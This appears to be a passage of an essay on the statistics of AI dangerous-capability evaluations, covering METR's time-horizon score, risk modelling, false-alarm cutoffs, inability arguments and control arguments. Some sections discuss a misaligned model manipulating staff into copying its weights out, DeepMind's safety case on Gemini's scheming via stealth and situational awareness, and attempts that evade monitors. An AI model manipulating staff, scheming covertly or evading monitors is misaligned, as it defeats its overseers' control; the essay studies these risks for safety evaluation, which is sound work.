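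METR's 2024 protocol uses a continuous measure. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take people, from a few minutes to over a hundred hours, with each level four times longer than the last. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds the seven averages to get a total, L. The agent's score is a horizon of 4ᴸ minutes. In one of METR's examples, an agent averages 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and zero on the other two. Its total is 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

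A single cutoff gives the same result for an agent just below it and one far below it. With a continuous score, a developer can see how fast its models are approaching the danger level, forecast the effect of more training, and state the buffer in the same units. The developer can also attach different safeguards to different scores. Cutoffs are still necessary, but the score makes them easier to set and adjust.

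Averaging has a drawback when successes are rare: raising the success rate on one level from 0% to 10% lengthens the horizon by about 15%, the same as raising it from 70% to 80%. METR accepted that the change from 0% should count for more, but kept the simple average because its tasks were mostly routine ones that a dangerous autonomous agent would have to do reliably, dozens at a time. For something like building a biological weapon, where one success among many attempts could be enough, METR suggested giving the agent about ten times the budget and letting it decide how to divide that between attempts.

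### What a task score says about risk to society

All of these rules concern test tasks, and success rates on those tasks may be a poor guide to how many people could be hurt. Anderson-Samways and colleagues made this objection to Anthropic's 2023 replication rule, calling its boundary "difficult to quantify in terms of societal risk". They wanted developers to define thresholds as absolute yearly probabilities of catastrophe, as regulators of other dangerous industries do, with a separate threshold for each type of risk.

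*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the more general criticism that people often treat frequencies in safety benchmarks as real-world probabilities, usually without confidence intervals. It suggests adjusting the frequencies for how often the tested situation occurs in actual use.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks an attack scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a completed attack. It first estimates these values without AI, then estimates how each would change for models of different ability.

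An attack might have three steps with success rates of 50%, 40% and 50%, so 10% of attempts succeed. If a model raises the middle step to 80%, the attack succeeds 20% of the time and, other things being equal, the expected damage doubles. If it instead raised a step from 95% to 100%, the expected damage would hardly change. A developer could use this calculation to find the benchmark score at which expected damage exceeds an agreed limit, and set its cutoff there.

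Experts judge how a benchmark score translates into the odds of each step in an attack. The scores themselves are measured, and the estimates without AI draw on records of past attacks as well as expert review. The researchers show experts a benchmark task and ask how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with a model that could do that task but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence, discusses the answers with the others, then revises them. The researchers repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty and fill in the values between them. They then draw repeatedly at random from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the yearly damage.

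*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine types of cyberattack. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect on one type. For all nine, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The simulated experts' probabilities were similar to the humans', but they usually predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attacks. The human estimates varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the mapping is least certain for the most capable models. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

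The method also handles rare successes poorly. The experts assume that a model "can" do a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. An agent that succeeds once in ten therefore counts as unable to do it, even if that rate is enough for an attacker who can retry. Researchers could also ask experts about lower success rates, but this would add work to a process that already takes up to a month part-time per scenario.

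So risk modelling only partly answers the objection. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the results of risk modelling as a way to find the steps that limit an attack and to inform thresholds, which seems a fair account of what it can do now. Risk modelling replaces one unexplained cutoff with many explicit guesses, so critics can argue about the ones that matter most. It falls further short in biology, where Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to derive any numerical threshold.

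### Cutoffs that trigger too often

The opposite objection is that very low cutoffs will trigger so often that developers revise or ignore them. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks with ten trials each, any success triggers safeguards, and the scorer wrongly accepts one failure in 1,000. A model that can't do any of the tasks will trigger the safeguards about 33% of the time (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). A developer that tests six such models in a year has a 91% chance of at least one false alarm.

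Something similar has happened with a threshold set in words, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic wrote in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that "many models already" met the threshold if it was read literally. Anthropic said that this reading did not match the risks it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. It may well be right about the risks, but a threshold does little to constrain anyone if its author reinterprets it once models reach it.

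One reply is that a low cutoff need not trigger expensive safeguards. METR proposed its 2024 protocol as a conservative early warning. When a model crossed the cutoff, the developer would often do best to pause and build more thorough, better-targeted tests instead of paying to reduce a risk that might not exist.

The right cutoff depends on the response it triggers. If putting full safeguards on a harmless model is a tenth as bad as missing a dangerous one, the safeguards are worth applying when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 9%. If closer testing is a hundredth as burdensome as the safeguards and would reliably identify a dangerous model, it is worth doing when that chance is above only 0.1%. A developer can therefore justify a very low cutoff for closer testing and a much higher one for full safeguards.

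However, METR warned that developers who write new tests after a model has crossed the warning line will be under intense pressure to design them so that the model is judged safe. It recommended that independent experts, and where possible the public, scrutinise the new tests and their results. A developer could also commit in advance to applying the full safeguards if the new tests have not ruled out the danger by a set date.

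## What can an inability argument still claim when the success rate is not zero?

If a model has failed every trial of a dangerous task, its developer can argue that the model can't do it. One genuine success refutes that claim, even though the model may still be far too unreliable to cause the harm in question. Any remaining safety argument depends on how the developer extrapolates from test results to real attacks.

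### Where a success does its damage

An inability argument usually has four steps:

1. The proxy tasks are no harder than the real attack.
2. The evaluators elicited the model's abilities at least as well as any likely attacker could.
3. With that elicitation, the model's success rate on the proxy tasks is below a cutoff, c.
4. So the harm is out of reach.

The first two steps let the developer apply the measured rate to real attacks. If the proxy tasks are no harder than the attack, and no attacker can get better performance from the model than the evaluators did, then the probability that a real attempt succeeds is at most c. If c is zero, the model cannot carry out the attack, but no number of failed trials can establish that c is zero.

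If c is above zero, the developer can record a success and still be right about step 3. Step 4 then needs another premise about how many attempts people will make. With N attempts, the expected number of successes is at most N × c, and the developer has to show that this number is tolerable. The argument now claims only that the model cannot succeed often enough to matter in a particular setting. That claim could therefore hold during internal testing and fail once the model is publicly released, when many more people can try.

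A success also weakens step 2. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, reinforcement learning has successes to reward, so someone may be able to raise the rate well above what the evaluators measured. A success weakens step 1 least, since a model that once completed an easy proxy task may still be unable to carry out the real attack. But a developer who relies on the gap between the proxy and the real attack needs a harder proxy task on which the model still fails.

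*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change in AI safety cases generally. Safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants are mostly deductive, because engineers build to a specification and can predict how each part will behave. Developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it, so they have to rely more on statistical inference.

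### How a published template treats partial success

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at GovAI and AISI, is the most detailed template for an inability argument about hacking. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides that claim into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges.

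Goemans and colleagues allow a developer to claim inability even if the model solves some challenges. They compare its score with those of people at different skill levels, and the claim holds if the model can't raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Suppose apprentices using only internet search solve 30% of the challenges, and non-experts using the model solve 20%. The developer could still claim inability.

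This is a sensible way to measure skill, but it can miss the danger of rapid retries. An agent that scores below an apprentice might make thousands of attempts in the time the apprentice makes one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem and call for further research on how AI could make attacks larger or more frequent, as well as more skilled.

They also advise developers to begin with the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder attacks either. But if it occasionally succeeds at an easy one, the developer can no longer make that inference and has to test the harder attacks separately.

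The claims in the template are binary, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that attaching probabilities to them might be more accurate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied a method from safety engineering to an inability argument about cyber misuse, but found it hard to quantify confidence in the conclusion. AISI calls the template a proof of concept and notes that a full safety case would also have to cover matters such as the developer's safety culture.

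### What 99% confidence costs

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, consider a misaligned model used internally by its developer that tries to manipulate staff, for example into copying its weights to an outside server. As an example of an acceptable threshold, they suggest 99% confidence that the model's success rate is below 0.1% on each task in the test suite.

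Without a single success, this takes n trials such that 0.999ⁿ is at most 1%:

n = ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 4,603

At AISI's average of about $10 per hacking trial, 4,603 trials would cost about $46,000 per task. Manipulation is harder to test because a realistic evaluation, Dassanayake and colleagues think, needs human participants. If each trial were a half-hour conversation, the same number of trials would take about 2,300 hours of participants' time per task.

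The developer should also expect some successes. A model with a true success rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the maximum the standard allows, has a 37% chance of succeeding at least once in 4,603 trials of a task. On a suite of ten such tasks, the chance of at least one success is 99%. A rule that allows no successes across the suite would therefore reject nearly every model with this success rate.

The developer can still meet the standard if the model succeeds once, but it needs more trials. It would need about 6,640 to allow for one success, 8,400 for two and 10,000 for three, and it has to choose the number in advance. Suppose it plans 4,603 trials, sees one success, and then extends the test to 6,640. A model whose true rate is exactly 0.1% would pass this procedure about 1.6% of the time, so the developer could no longer claim 99% confidence. Further extensions would lower the confidence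 even more.

Even a 0.1% success rate does not establish inability. If a model tried to manipulate each of 1,000 employees once, with an independent 0.1% chance of success each time, it would have a 63% chance of manipulating at least one. Elsewhere in their framework, Dassanayake and colleagues give one in a million per year as an example of a tolerable risk that a model exfiltrates its own weights. If every successful manipulation led to exfiltration, a model with a 0.1% success rate would meet that limit only if it made at most one attempt per thousand years. They don't derive one figure from the other, and other barriers may stop a model that has manipulated someone. But a developer who used both figures would need to explain what else keeps the risk of exfiltration within the limit.

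Dassanayake and colleagues also describe indirect inability arguments, in which the developer shows that the model lacks an ability it would need, such as long-term planning or understanding other people's beliefs. They consider these arguments weaker, because the list of necessary abilities may be incomplete and strength in one may make up for weakness in another. A genuine success on the full task is especially damaging to such an argument, because it proves that the model either has the supposedly missing ability, at least some of the time, or doesn't need it.

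### How Google DeepMind's argument fared

Google DeepMind has published an inability argument about scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend) by Gemini 2.5 Pro when it is used inside the company. DeepMind's researchers argue that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances). They then argue from proxy tasks that the model lacks at least one of the two.

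This structure allows for occasional successes. The stealth claim requires only that the model do worse than humans, and the situational-awareness tests have a threshold pass rate. If the evidence on one ability turned out to be unsound, the evidence on the other could in principle still support the conclusion.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes how a team of six spent about four person-months examining the argument. They weighed the evidence using confirmation theory, which measures how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They gave their verdicts in words because they thought the necessary probabilities were too subjective.

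| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| It fails the situational-awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| It lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

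Failing the tests is weaker evidence that a model lacks situational awareness in general than that it lacks the tested behaviours. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without situational awareness fails the tests 95% of the time, while a model with the tested behaviours fails only 20% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks those behaviours by 4.75, which raises a 50% probability to 83%. But a model might have a kind of situational awareness that the tests hardly measure, and fail them 70% of the time. If that is the alternative, the same failure raises a 50% probability that the model lacks situational awareness to only 58%.

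Barrett and colleagues thought the tests were narrow. In nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks, the model must realise that it has to change a configuration file before it can finish its work. A model might fail because it is bad at using tools, and the tests mostly leave out situational awareness that it might gain from its prompts or from memory across sessions. They also considered the threshold pass rate arbitrary. For stealth, they found a task that required the model to cover its tracks especially informative, but they thought failure on a long strategy task could just as well reflect poor planning as poor stealth.

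They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. The example is not decisive, since a model that sabotaged an update on purpose would still have to get it past review. But it shows that one bad change can cause severe harm, so an agent that usually gets caught could still cause it.

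In their review, Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's argument by the standards of a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They had limited contact with DeepMind and deliberately looked for ways to show that the system was unsafe. Even so, they seem right in their main finding that the tests are reasonable evidence that the model rarely does certain things in certain settings, but much weaker evidence that it could not cause severe harm.

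### When a clean test proves little

Better-designed tasks would not remove the statistical limit on what a clean test, meaning one with no successes, can establish. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, calculates where that limit lies. Kaur compares two possibilities, that a harmful result occurs at rate p and that it occurs half as often. After n independent trials without one, the odds on the higher rate change by a factor of

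((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2))ⁿ ≈ e^(−np/2)

The evaluator needs about 2 × ln F ÷ p trials to cut those odds by a factor of F. The table gives Kaur's figures.

| Higher rate | Clean trials to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

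If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean test can halve the odds only for rates above about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for larger tests and use other kinds of evidence.

The exact boundary depends on which rates the evaluator is comparing. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate takes about twice as many trials as distinguishing it from zero. This changes the boundary only by a factor of two, which leaves it far above a tolerable rate of, say, 1 in 10 million. A limit of 100,000 trials is also generous, because at $10 or more each they would cost at least $1 million.

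Kaur's comparison also shows that the effect of a single success depends on the question. Suppose an evaluator sees one success in 520 trials. This result favours a success rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly seven, because a 1% rate would have produced about five successes on average. It also favours 0.1% over 0.05%, but only by a factor of about 1.5. If the success is reproducible and not a scoring error, it shows that the model can do the task at all, though the result can still support a claim that the model rarely succeeds.

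### Can easier tasks and wide margins carry the claim?

An evaluator can avoid running thousands of trials by choosing a task that a dangerous model would pass often. Suppose that any model able to carry out a real attack once in a thousand attempts would pass an easier version half the time. Such a model would have a less than 1% chance (0.5⁷) of failing the easier version seven times in a row, so seven straight failures would give the evaluator about the same confidence as 4,603 straight failures at the real attack.

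Kaur's formula supports this defence. The strength of the evidence depends on how differently dangerous and harmless models perform, so a test that a dangerous model passes 90% of the time and a harmless one 10% gives strong evidence in a few trials. One failure cuts the odds that the tested model is dangerous by a factor of nine. But if the harmless model would pass 85% of the time, the factor is only 1.5. An easy task can therefore help show that a model is harmless only if harmless models usually fail it.

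The evaluator also has to know how often a dangerous model would pass the easy task. Kaur recommends measuring this with a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability. Laboratories often build such models, Kaur says, but almost never report how often the test detects them. Without that figure, inferring that a model cannot do the hard task because it failed the easy one depends on judgement. The inference would be wrong for a model that struggles with the easy task but has an unusual way of completing the hard one.

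Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solve even the longest tasks in AISI's narrow hacking suite nearly every time. Their developers can therefore no longer use failure on such tasks as evidence of inability.

A more basic objection is that evaluations can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success proves an ability, but a failure may only mean nobody has yet found the right tools, training or prompts. In their example, the long-superseded GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in a test. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

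Goemans and colleagues would set a conservative threshold, so that the model would still not be dangerous if elicitation improved somewhat. The GPT-4 Turbo case suggests how wide the margin might have to be. If a success rate of 10% would be dangerous and better elicitation might raise the measured rate 14-fold, the developer has to show that the measured rate is below about 0.7%. At 95% confidence, that takes about 420 trials without a success, compared with 29 to show that the rate is below 10%. This is feasible for many tasks, but nobody has shown that 14 is the right factor for another model or task, and no multiplier can be applied to a rate of zero.

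Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that easier tasks give enough warning. A model might gain an easy ability and a dangerous one at the same time, for example through one new scaffold. This objection is strongest against forecasts about future models. An evaluator can test an existing model for both abilities with the new scaffold, but not with scaffolds that don't exist yet.

They concede that for misuse, evaluators need to find only what attackers could find, not everything the model could do. But the evaluators' advantage over attackers depends on keeping the weights secure, and it may not hold against a state with its own experts and secret data.

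So the objection defeats an unconditional "cannot", but not a claim about particular attackers. If a positive control shows that the tests would have caught a dangerous model, easier tasks and wide margins can support the claim that amateurs using a closed model through its normal interface won't succeed more than some small fraction of the time. They give much less support to a claim about a misaligned model acting by itself, because the model might use abilities that no human evaluator found.

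### What a developer can do after a rare success

If a model has succeeded once in 100 trials, the developer can no longer claim inability, and the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 4.7%. The easiest response is to narrow the claim. For an attacker who gets only two attempts, the chance of at least one success is at most about 9% (1 − 0.953²), which may be acceptable if the harm is moderate. A third attempt raises that limit to about 13%.

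The developer then has to explain why the attacker would get only two attempts. The target might shut the attacker out after a failure, or the provider might close the account. In the second case, the narrower claim already depends on a safeguard. A claim limited to a particular setting can also go out of date quickly. An inability claim about well-defended networks might have seemed reasonable after AISI's tests in April 2026, but much less so after GPT-6 Astra's results on Zero Energy in December.

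More trials make sense if the developer has reason to think the true rate is well below the cutoff. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need 473 trials in total with only that one success, which means 373 more failures in a row. The chance of getting those failures is about 47% if the true rate is 0.2%. If the true rate is 1%, the chance is about 2%, and the money would probably be better spent on safeguards. If the successful transcript shows a method the agent could repeat, improving the agent's setup will probably reveal more than running more trials with the old one.

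Otherwise the developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, instead of relying on inability. Dassanayake and colleagues call this a control argument. For manipulation, they propose monitoring conversations, restricting how information passes between the model and staff, and strengthening people's defences. For misuse, the safeguards would include refusals, monitoring and limits on access. A developer could also argue that the model is trustworthy and would not attempt the harm, but this helps little against misuse.

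The measured success rate is still useful in a control argument. If at most 4.7% of attempts would succeed without safeguards, and at most 1% of attempts get past the safeguards, the combined rate is at most 0.047%, or about 1 in 2,100. This holds only if the attempts that get past the safeguards are no more likely to succeed than the rest. They may well be more likely to succeed, because someone skilled enough to evade a monitor may also be good at getting results from the model. Evaluators should therefore test the safeguards with the same strong elicitation they used to measure the success rate. Showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of attempts takes about 300 attempts without a miss, by the same arithmetic as for failed trials.

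Safety engineers would want more evidence than test results, even for safeguards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI developers tend to call a system safe because they found no problem at release. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. For AI, this could mean changing training so that the model never learns the dangerous skill, and planning how to respond if a safeguard fails after release.

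When Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's argument, they found that it assumed effective human oversight without giving evidence of how reviewers and monitors perform. DeepMind itself had noted that commercial pressure might lead a developer to oversee AI less closely than it oversees people. Barrett and colleagues suggest tying the safety case to specific oversight measures, so that it no longer applies if the developer doesn't put them in place.
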